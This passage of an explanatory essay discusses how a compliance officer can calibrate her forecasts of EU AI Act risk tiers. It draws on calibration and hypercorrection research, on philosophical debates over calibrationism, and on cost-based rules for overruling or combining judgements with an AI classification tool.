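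Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence. A course that lowers confidence would make such forecasts worse, so the officer should check her own log for overconfidence before following general advice to be more cautious.

### Learning confidence from an AI

People could also learn from the probability that a classification tool can display with each answer. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered trial in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type of cell that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each. They then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and then judged new images without help.

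The AI was right about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for the novices. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted cell type.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities was better calibrated in the final test than in the first round, although all three groups had seen 100 right answers. Its reliability term, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups. People seem to have copied the AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells were harder to judge.

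The trial tested people immediately after the practice, on one visual task, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts or would occur with legal questions. But it does suggest that if the officer is right 70% of the time and practises with a tool that usually states 97%, she may copy its confidence without matching its accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence moved towards an AI's, and that calibration got worse among those who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. It is safer to hide the tool's probabilities during practice and show only its tier and reasons.

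### Errors made with high confidence

Butterfield and Metcalfe reported in 2001 that after people had seen the right answers, the errors they had been most confident about were the most likely to be corrected in a later test. The researchers had expected these errors to be the hardest to correct. Metcalfe and Eich (2019) cite 11 studies in support of this hypercorrection effect, the oldest from 1976.

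The officer will therefore probably remember the correct tier well if she gave 95% to "no specific duties" and the tool was high-risk. She is less likely to remember it if she was split between tiers. She may need to review the wrong forecasts she was unsure about a second time, and she can find them only if she recorded her confidence each time.

Memory is a poor substitute for that record. In *People's hypercorrection of high-confidence errors* (2011), people were more likely to claim that they had known the right answer all along when they had confidently given a wrong one. Researchers also need a confidence rating for each answer. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of whether feedback helps people detect deepfake videos, participants rated their confidence only after judging all the videos in each set, so the study couldn't show whether feedback had changed their confidence.

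The feedback also has to include the correct tier. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) found that people easily corrected confident errors as long as the feedback gave them the correct answer. The timing seems less important, since *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) found that delaying the feedback did not reduce the effect. This is useful to an officer who records a batch of forecasts before looking up any of the tiers.

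Most hypercorrection studies asked people general-knowledge questions in a laboratory and later retested them on the same questions. Remembering that the draft guidelines exempt CV parsers is a similar task. Applying the reason for that exemption to an unfamiliar product is harder, and these studies don't show that people will be able to do it.

### How long the gains last and where they transfer

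In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh found that after a week people still corrected their confident errors more often than their less confident ones, but that some of the confident errors had come back. The officer could retest herself on her most confident wrong forecasts a few weeks after learning the classifications.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits of calibration training can last for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 15 people from the training experiments answered 500 questions three months to a year later. Their calibration error was 0.0055, versus 0.0118 for 12 untrained people. When the trained group said they were certain, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the untrained group, who claimed certainty more than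 twice as often.

However, the test may have made the trained group look better calibrated than they were. They got 67% of the answers right, the same as in their last training session, so they may have learned only how confident to be on questions of that difficulty. Participants were about 24 percentage points more accurate on the easier half of the questions than on the harder half. If their confidence had matched this difference in difficulty, each person's confidence would have risen as much as their accuracy. On average, it rose only 30% as much in the trained group and 37% as much in the untrained group.

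The same study tested eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence. All eight were underconfident, by an average of 7 points. They adjusted to difficulty better than the other groups, with a figure of 60%, but they seem to have overcorrected for overconfidence. A forecaster who has just read about overconfidence could overcorrect in the same way on her next batch of tier forecasts.

Training doesn't reliably carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 11 training sessions led to modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Kelly and Mandel's two tasks were both about city populations, yet the analysts who improved most on one were no more likely to improve on the other. An officer who wants better tier forecasts should therefore practise on deployment scenarios. By 1982, Lichtenstein was suggesting in her paper on the conditions for calibration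 that efforts to train calibration may be misplaced.

### Limits of feedback on risk tiers

The successful experiments gave people feedback on far more judgements than most firms can collect. Someone who classifies 20 systems a year would need five years to match the 100 answers used for each of Stone and Opel's graphs, and ten years to match the 200 in one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions.

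Feedback on a small number of forecasts can make a good forecaster worse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated officer makes 20 forecasts at 80% confidence and, by chance, gets only 14 right. If she then says 70% where she would have said 80%, she will be underconfident by 10 points. She can instead lower her confidence by less until she has more results.

Forecasters get the least feedback on the highest tiers. If 2% of the systems a firm considers are prohibited, a forecaster who logs 20 scenarios a year has a 67% chance of seeing no prohibited systems that year. She then can't tell from her log whether she would recognise one, although missing one could cost the firm more than any other error. Extra prohibited examples would help her learn the rule but could distort her sense of how common such systems are. For instance, prohibited systems make up 21% of the scenarios that Davvetas and colleagues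 published. She should therefore leave the extra examples out when she judges her calibration.

What she learns can also go out of date when the law changes, as with the ban on "undressing" apps. Lessons from capability tests may hold only until the next generation of models. When a scheme or a model changes, she should start a new series in her log and expect to be less accurate for a while.

### Learning to imitate the classifier

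People who get feedback learn to predict its source. This helps a forecaster who wants to predict the help desk's answer or a company's next announcement. But if she wants to understand the law, she may learn the classifier's mistakes along with the rules, and she won't be able to tell from her improving score.

She can test for this by holding back some scenarios that someone has also classified by a different method:

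1. She sets aside 80 scenarios and divides them at random into two sets of 40.
2. The tool classifies all 80. A panel of lawyers does so too, working from the text of the Act without seeing the tool's answers.
3. The officer forecasts the first set, without a reveal.
4. She practises on other scenarios, and the tool's tier is revealed after each forecast.
5. She forecasts the second set, again without a reveal.
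6. A colleague scores both sets twice, once against the tool's tiers and once against the panel's.

Suppose each set contains 12 minimal-risk systems and the tool wrongly places eight of them in the limited-risk tier. The model in Davvetas and colleagues' test made this mistake about as often. The tool agrees with the lawyers on everything else. Before practising, the officer places all 12 correctly and makes ten mistakes on the other 28 systems. She learns only to copy the tool's eight mistakes from practice.

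| Her favoured tier matches | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 22 of 40 (55%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| The lawyers | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

If the colleague had scored her only against the tool, she would have seemed to be learning quickly. If she had learned the law instead, she would also have agreed with the lawyers more often than before. The colleague should also compare her confidence with her accuracy against each set of tiers. If her stated confidence now averages 75%, she is well calibrated about the tool but overconfident about the law by 20 points.

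The two sets need to be equally difficult, or the comparison will mislead. Dividing the items at random helps, and a firm with several forecasters can give half of them the second set first. Kelly and Mandel matched their sets of true-or-false questions using results from earlier participants, who had averaged 69.2% on one set and 68.6% on the other. A comparison group that practises without seeing the answers also helps, because people may improve through repetition alone, as some of Stone and Opel's students did.

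Even with these precautions, a change of 20 points between two sets of 40 scenarios is only about two standard errors, so detecting a smaller change takes more scenarios. If the test suggests that she is copying the tool's mistakes, she can practise on the lawyers' classifications instead, or read the relevant article of the Act before accepting each of the tool's answers.

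## How far to rely on one's own risk intuition

Suppose the compliance officer's log shows ten systems to which she gave a 90% chance of falling below the high-risk tier, and seven of them did. She now feels 90% sure that an eleventh will too. Many philosophers think she should be only about 70% sure. Their advice follows from a view called calibrationism, and the objections to that view affect how a forecaster should use her log.

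### The argument for matching confidence to the record

The argument has four premises:

1. Of her past forecasts at 90%, 70% came true.
2. The new case resembles those cases in the ways that affect how reliable she is.
3. She has no sign that she is more reliable this time, apart from the reasoning that led her to the forecast.
4. Her confidence in a conclusion should equal how reliable she can expect to be in reaching it.

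It follows that she should be 70% sure.

Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, uses the case of a pilot flying to Hawaii to explain why the argument needs its third premise, which is easy to overlook. The pilot calculates that she has enough fuel. Ground control then warns her that thin air at her altitude can impair reasoning, and that pilots who do such calculations there get the right answer only 50% of the time. Many people think she should now be 50% sure of reaching Hawaii.

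A cocky pilot could accept the warning and stay confident, reasoning that he has done the calculation and there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times a pilot gets it right. To rule this out, calibrationists require people to estimate their reliability without relying on the reasoning in question. The officer would make the pilot's mistake if she thought, "I miss three in ten of these, but this tool really is low-risk, so it must be one of the other seven."

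Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) asks whether people should treat their own beliefs like an instrument's readings. If a thermometer is right half the time and shows 53 degrees, a sensible person is 50% sure that it is 53 degrees. White formulated a similar rule for beliefs but stopped short of defending it. When someone is unsure how reliable she is, the rule averages the possible rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the officer thinks it equally likely that she is right 70% or 90% of the time, under this rule she should be 80% sure of her forecast.

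Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, show what can go wrong without such a rule. Anton, an anaesthesiologist, correctly works out that a patient needs dose B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast that leave doctors right only 60% of the time. The mushrooms are in fact harmless. If Anton stays fully confident about this patient and the next twenty, he can count every answer as correct because he still believes it, and conclude that the mushrooms had no effect on him without checking a single dose. The officer would make the same mistake if she counted disputed forecasts as hits because she still agreed with them.

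### Does the record crowd out the facts of the case?

The main objection to the rule is that it doesn't depend on what the evidence supports. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine that Anton has a colleague, Anna, who studies the same medical evidence, wrongly chooses dose A, and hears the same story about mushrooms. Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% sure of B and Anna 60% sure of A, and both are fully rational, even though Anna misread the evidence.

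Sliwa and Horowitz propose that people should instead apply their expected reliability to whichever answer the evidence actually favours. Anton and Anna should then both be 60% sure of B. But Anna can't follow this advice, because she thinks the evidence favours A and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out, she can't tell from the 60% figure that she is wrong.

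Schoenfield argues that calibrationists face one of two problems. If people match their confidence in their own conclusion to their reliability, almost any belief becomes rational for someone with a good record, however badly she reasoned in that case. If they do this for whatever the evidence supports, it is unclear why their reliability should matter, since it measures how often their own judgements are right.

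The second version can also lead people to correct for the same bias twice. In Schoenfield's example, a parent is 80% sure that her child will win a dance competition, and learns that she always overestimates her children's chances by 20 points. She should drop to 60%. But if she then reasons that the evidence must support 60%, and that she should be 20 points below whatever the evidence supports, she will arrive at 40%. Similarly, if the officer has already lowered her forecast because of her log, and a manager who has seen the log lowers it again, the firm will act on a figure that nobody has reason to believe.

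Some philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, reject the argument altogether. They hold that a person should believe what her evidence about the question supports, even while she doubts that she has read it correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if evidence of unreliability can suspend a rule for weighing evidence, similar evidence could suspend the rule for when to suspend it, and so on without end. Weatherson argues more simply that a rule still applies to someone who has been told she may have broken it.

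The trouble with this position is that it allows Anton to say that he has probably misread the evidence, but that B is the right dose, and reach for the syringe. Lasonen-Aarnio has since accepted that a person who behaves like this is open to criticism. The belief may fit the evidence in this case, but a habit of ignoring such warnings will serve the person badly over time.

That concession is close to Schoenfield's own answer. She suggests treating calibrationism as advice on how to reason, and leaving the question of what the evidence supports to a separate theory. In later work she compares the plan that is best to make with the plan that is best to carry out. Someone who has to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10:00, even though planning to leave at 10:30 would be better for a person who kept to it. The same applies to the officer when she decides how to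 treat her future forecasts. Reading every scenario correctly would be best, but since she won't, she should plan for the mistakes she usually makes.

Schoenfield adds that anyone who knows what the evidence supports should simply believe it. Someone forecasting a tier can often find out what the evidence supports. If the help desk's page has an example that matches the tool, the officer should read it, and her record of guessing no longer matters much.

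Critics have also claimed that calibrationism conflicts with the standard Bayesian method of updating probabilities on new evidence. Topey (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location*, argues that it doesn't.

### Correcting each level of confidence separately

Sherrilyn Roush's version of the idea suits a forecasting log best. It starts from a calibration curve, which gives the real probability of an event, y, for each level of confidence, x, that a person states. Her rule is

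P(event, given that I state x and that such events have probability y) = y

Roush derives this from two widely held assumptions: that a person's probabilities should be consistent with one another, and that they should match what she believes the objective probabilities are.

Roush's rule, applied to the officer's earlier reliability table, would change her next 90% forecast to 70% and leave her next 20% forecast unchanged. The facts of the case still matter because they determine how confident she feels, and her confidence determines which point on the curve applies. Anna can also follow the rule, but it won't correct her wrong answer.

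Correcting for miscalibration can mean raising one's confidence as well as lowering it. The eight experts who had read about overconfidence were underconfident by an average of 7 points. The size of the correction should also depend on the quality of the evidence about a forecaster's calibration curve. Ten forecasts justify a smaller correction than a hundred with the same hit rate.

### Which past cases count as similar

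The second premise is hard to satisfy because every new case resembles several groups of old ones. Suppose the officer got two of her four forecasts about recruitment tools right, and five of her six forecasts about other systems. If the new system is a recruitment tool, she could be 50% sure based on those four forecasts, or 70% sure based on all ten.

Philosophers call this the generality problem, and nobody has a formula that solves it. Narrower groups of past cases are more relevant but smaller. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time has a 35% chance of getting two or fewer out of four right, so the officer has little evidence that she is worse at recruitment tools. An estimate between her overall rate and her rate for recruitment tools, nearer to 70%, would be reasonable.

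She also shouldn't choose the group after forming a view of the new case. With ten varied forecasts, she can nearly always find a description that fits the new tool and leaves out her misses. Fixing a few categories in advance is safer, such as the area of use and whether she looked at the list of sensitive uses before forecasting.

That last category is compatible with the rule against relying on the reasoning in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that facts about how someone reasoned are often relevant to her reliability, and that ignoring them would be irrational. The officer may take into account that she checked the list, if forecasts made that way have a better record. But she may not treat her answer of "low-risk" as evidence that it is right.

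Her reliability also depends on how common each tier is. Suppose she recognises 80% of prohibited systems and 80% of permitted ones, and 2% of systems are prohibited. Among 1,000 systems, she will call 16 prohibited correctly and 196 wrongly. She is therefore right less than 8% of the time when she says "prohibited", although her overall accuracy is 80%. She has to work out her hit rate separately for each answer before applying it to a forecast.

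### When intuition deserves more trust

A record of ten forecasts leaves much doubt about a forecaster's skill, so it helps to ask whether the forecaster could have learned to judge such cases. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation has to offer regular cues to the outcome, and the person needs adequate feedback to learn what those cues mean.

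Common uses of AI partly meet the first condition. Whether software scores applicants or only files their CVs is a reliable clue to its tier under the AI Act. The cues are much less regular where the tier depends on a phrase such as "significant harm" or on how a provider advertises a general-purpose tool. The Delft participants, including those who knew the law, agreed little on such cases. Developers' capability tiers are also hard to judge by intuition, because each generation of models can do things the last could not, and the company decides how much doubt is enough to raise a tier.

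Feedback is the weaker point, because a compliance officer sees few classifications a year and lawyers rarely check the systems she thinks are low-risk. The firm still relies most on her low-risk forecasts, because it launches those systems without further review.

So an officer who has looked up dozens of recruitment tools can give some weight to her first impression of another. Her impression of a system that estimates truck drivers' fatigue deserves far less weight, even if it feels just as clear. In the study of AI-generated text, people who had received no feedback did worse than chance when most confident. The virologists' forecasts of novices' success showed that knowledge of a neighbouring subject isn't enough either.

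### Overruling a classification tool

Firms that use a questionnaire or a language model to classify AI systems need to know when a person should overrule the tool. The goal is to find the tier that the law requires, and the tool's answer is only evidence of that tier. An override helps when the person is right more often than the tool in the cases where they disagree. Their accuracy in those cases may be quite different from their overall accuracy.

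Experiments on AI advice give some idea of how people's judgment compares with an AI's. Participants in Subramanian and colleagues' study would have been right five percentage points more often if they had always accepted the AI's top suggestion. Judging by the published figures, the radiologists who diagnosed first disagreed with the AI on roughly 13% of findings. The AI was about four points more accurate overall, which implies that it was right in roughly two out of three disagreements.

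The radiologists were still right in the other third. People who defer too readily get such cases wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues' participants often did when the AI was wrong. Banning overrides would produce the wrong answer in every such case.

A firm can do better by looking at which answers the tool tends to get wrong. The model that Davvetas and colleagues tested was right 97% of the time when it said "minimal risk" but only 51% of the time when it said "limited risk". Suppose the officer is right 75% of the time in both situations, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If she disagrees with an answer of "minimal", the model is about 11 times as likely as she is to be right. If she disagrees with "limited", she is about three times as likely to be right. The same person should therefore nearly always accept one answer and be ready to overrule the other. (Legal experts had not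 checked the labels behind these figures, so a firm would need to measure its own tool.)

The best reason to overrule a tool is a fact that wasn't available to it. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a blog post on statistics, makes this point about predictive models in general. If a model's probabilities are calibrated and a person knows nothing else about the case, she can't do better than to act on them, but she may be able to if she has other information.

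Suppose a tool classifies a product as low-risk because the provider's form says that it "organises CVs", and 10% of the products that get this answer turn out to be high-risk. The officer attends a demonstration and sees recruiters open only the five CVs at the top of a ranked list. If she would expect to see this with 90% of high-risk products and 10% of the others, the chance that the product is high-risk rises from 10% to 50%:

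(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.50

The calculation works only for a new fact, one the tool hasn't already used. If the form had included the ranking, the 10% would already reflect it, and the officer would be counting it twice. A strong feeling that the product is dangerous isn't a new fact.

A reviewer who disagrees with the tool's risk tier can often avoid overriding it by correcting the description of the deployment and running the tool again. If the new tier matches her own, the original description was the problem. If the tool cannot take into account the fact behind her disagreement, she can overrule it and record that fact. A colleague can later check whether overrides with a stated fact were right more often than those without one.

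### A decision with two tiers

How much self-doubt matters depends on what the firm stands to lose. Suppose there are two tiers, high-risk and low-risk, and a needless legal review costs €3,000. Missing a high-risk system costs €12,000 more than reviewing it in time. If p is the chance that the system is high-risk, skipping the review has an expected cost of €12,000p, and ordering it has an expected cost of €3,000(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 20%, so the firm should order a review whenever p is higher.

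The officer is 90% sure that the eleventh system is low-risk. The decision depends on whether the firm uses her stated confidence, her record or a mixture of the two:

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of high-risk | Expected cost of skipping | Expected cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated 90% | 10% | €1,200 | €2,700 |
| Her record: 7 of 10 right | 30% | €3,600 | €2,100 |
| Both, with her 90% counted as five cases | 23% | €2,800 | €2,300 |

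In the last row, her stated confidence counts as five earlier forecasts, 90% of which came true. Combining these with her ten real forecasts, seven of which came true, gives 11.5 out of 15, or about 77%, so the chance of high risk is about 23%. She would skip the review if she trusted her feeling, but would do it if she used either her record or the mixture.

The mixed estimate depends on how much weight she gives her confidence in this case relative to the log. If her stated 90% counted as ten cases, the chance of high risk would be exactly 20%, and with any more weight she would skip the review. One more success in the log would also change the decision, since eight out of ten would bring the mixed estimate down to 17%, and with so few forecasts, one more success is a matter of luck. If she had been right in 70 out of 100, giving her stated confidence the weight of five cases would only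 lower the chance of high risk from 30% to 29%.

A forecaster who gives extra weight to her stated confidence needs a reason that doesn't come from the case itself. The reason could be evidence that people with her training are usually well calibrated when they are 90% confident, or a course she has taken since her earlier forecasts. If she gives her confidence more weight because this tool seems especially harmless, she is relying on the same intuition she is trying to assess.

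The ratio of the two costs can matter as much as her calibration. If a missed case costs k times as much as a needless review, the firm should review when the chance of high risk exceeds 1/(1 + k). For a ratio of 2, this threshold is 33%, and all three estimates fall below it, so the firm should skip the review. For a ratio of 10, the threshold is 9%, and all three estimates exceed it, so the firm should order one. Her overconfidence affects this decision only when the ratio is between about 2.3 and 9. A firm with time for only one improvement might do better to estimate its costs than to debate whether she should be 70% or 77% sure.

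The log should have separate columns for her first estimate and the corrected one. If she recorded only corrected figures, her next reliability table would mix her judgement with earlier corrections, and nobody could tell how much correction she still needed. She can score both columns, and if the corrected forecasts don't score better over time, she should stop making the correction.

### Using other people's judgement as well

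If the officer's confidence doesn't match their accuracy, the firm could average the officer's forecast with a second person's rather than correct it. Suppose the officer gives the system a 10% chance of being high-risk and a colleague, working separately, gives it 40%. The average is 25%, which is enough to order the review.

Averaging two people's forecasts also guarantees a Brier score no worse than the average of their individual scores, and a better one whenever they disagree. With forecasts of 10% and 40%, the improvement is 0.0225, whichever tier turns out to be right. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the better forecaster's, and it won't correct a mistake that both people make. It can also be too cautious. If each person has noticed a different reason to think a tool is low-risk, the two reasons together justify more confidence than either forecast expresses.

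Another option is to order a review whenever two people, or a person and a tool, choose different tiers. According to calibrationism, if two equally reliable people disagree about which of two tiers applies, then before looking at the details, each has a 50% chance of being wrong. That is far above the 20% at which a review becomes worthwhile.

Suppose two people each classify 100 systems and each get 15 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 26 systems and make the same mistake on about two. Reviewing the disagreements would catch nearly all the errors, but it would take 26 reviews and a second person's time on every system. If they share half their mistakes, they will disagree on only 15 systems, and seven or eight shared mistakes will go unreviewed. People who dislike reviews may also start agreeing on answers in advance, so they should record their choices before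 they talk.

A firm could also let intuition raise a tier but never lower it. This makes sense because missing a high-risk system costs more than reviewing a harmless one, and it stops a product manager from arguing a system into a lower tier to meet a launch date. Suppose a tool puts 80 systems in the low tier, and eight of them are actually high-risk. Ignoring the officer's doubts would cost 8 × €12,000, or €96,000. If she catches five of the eight and also sends 14 harmless systems for review, the cost falls to €78,000. If she sends 25 harmless systems, it rises to €111,000, which is more than the cost of ignoring her. The rule therefore works badly for someone like the Delft participants who tended to call every system prohibited.

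The one-way rule also stops anyone from lowering a tier that the tool set too high, however obvious the mistake. Davvetas and colleagues' model, for example, put most minimal-risk scenarios in the limited-risk tier. A firm can allow exceptions when the officer cites a specific fact or a passage of the law, and a second person who hasn't seen her forecast reaches the same lower tier. This takes more time, but only for systems that somebody has a stated reason to move.
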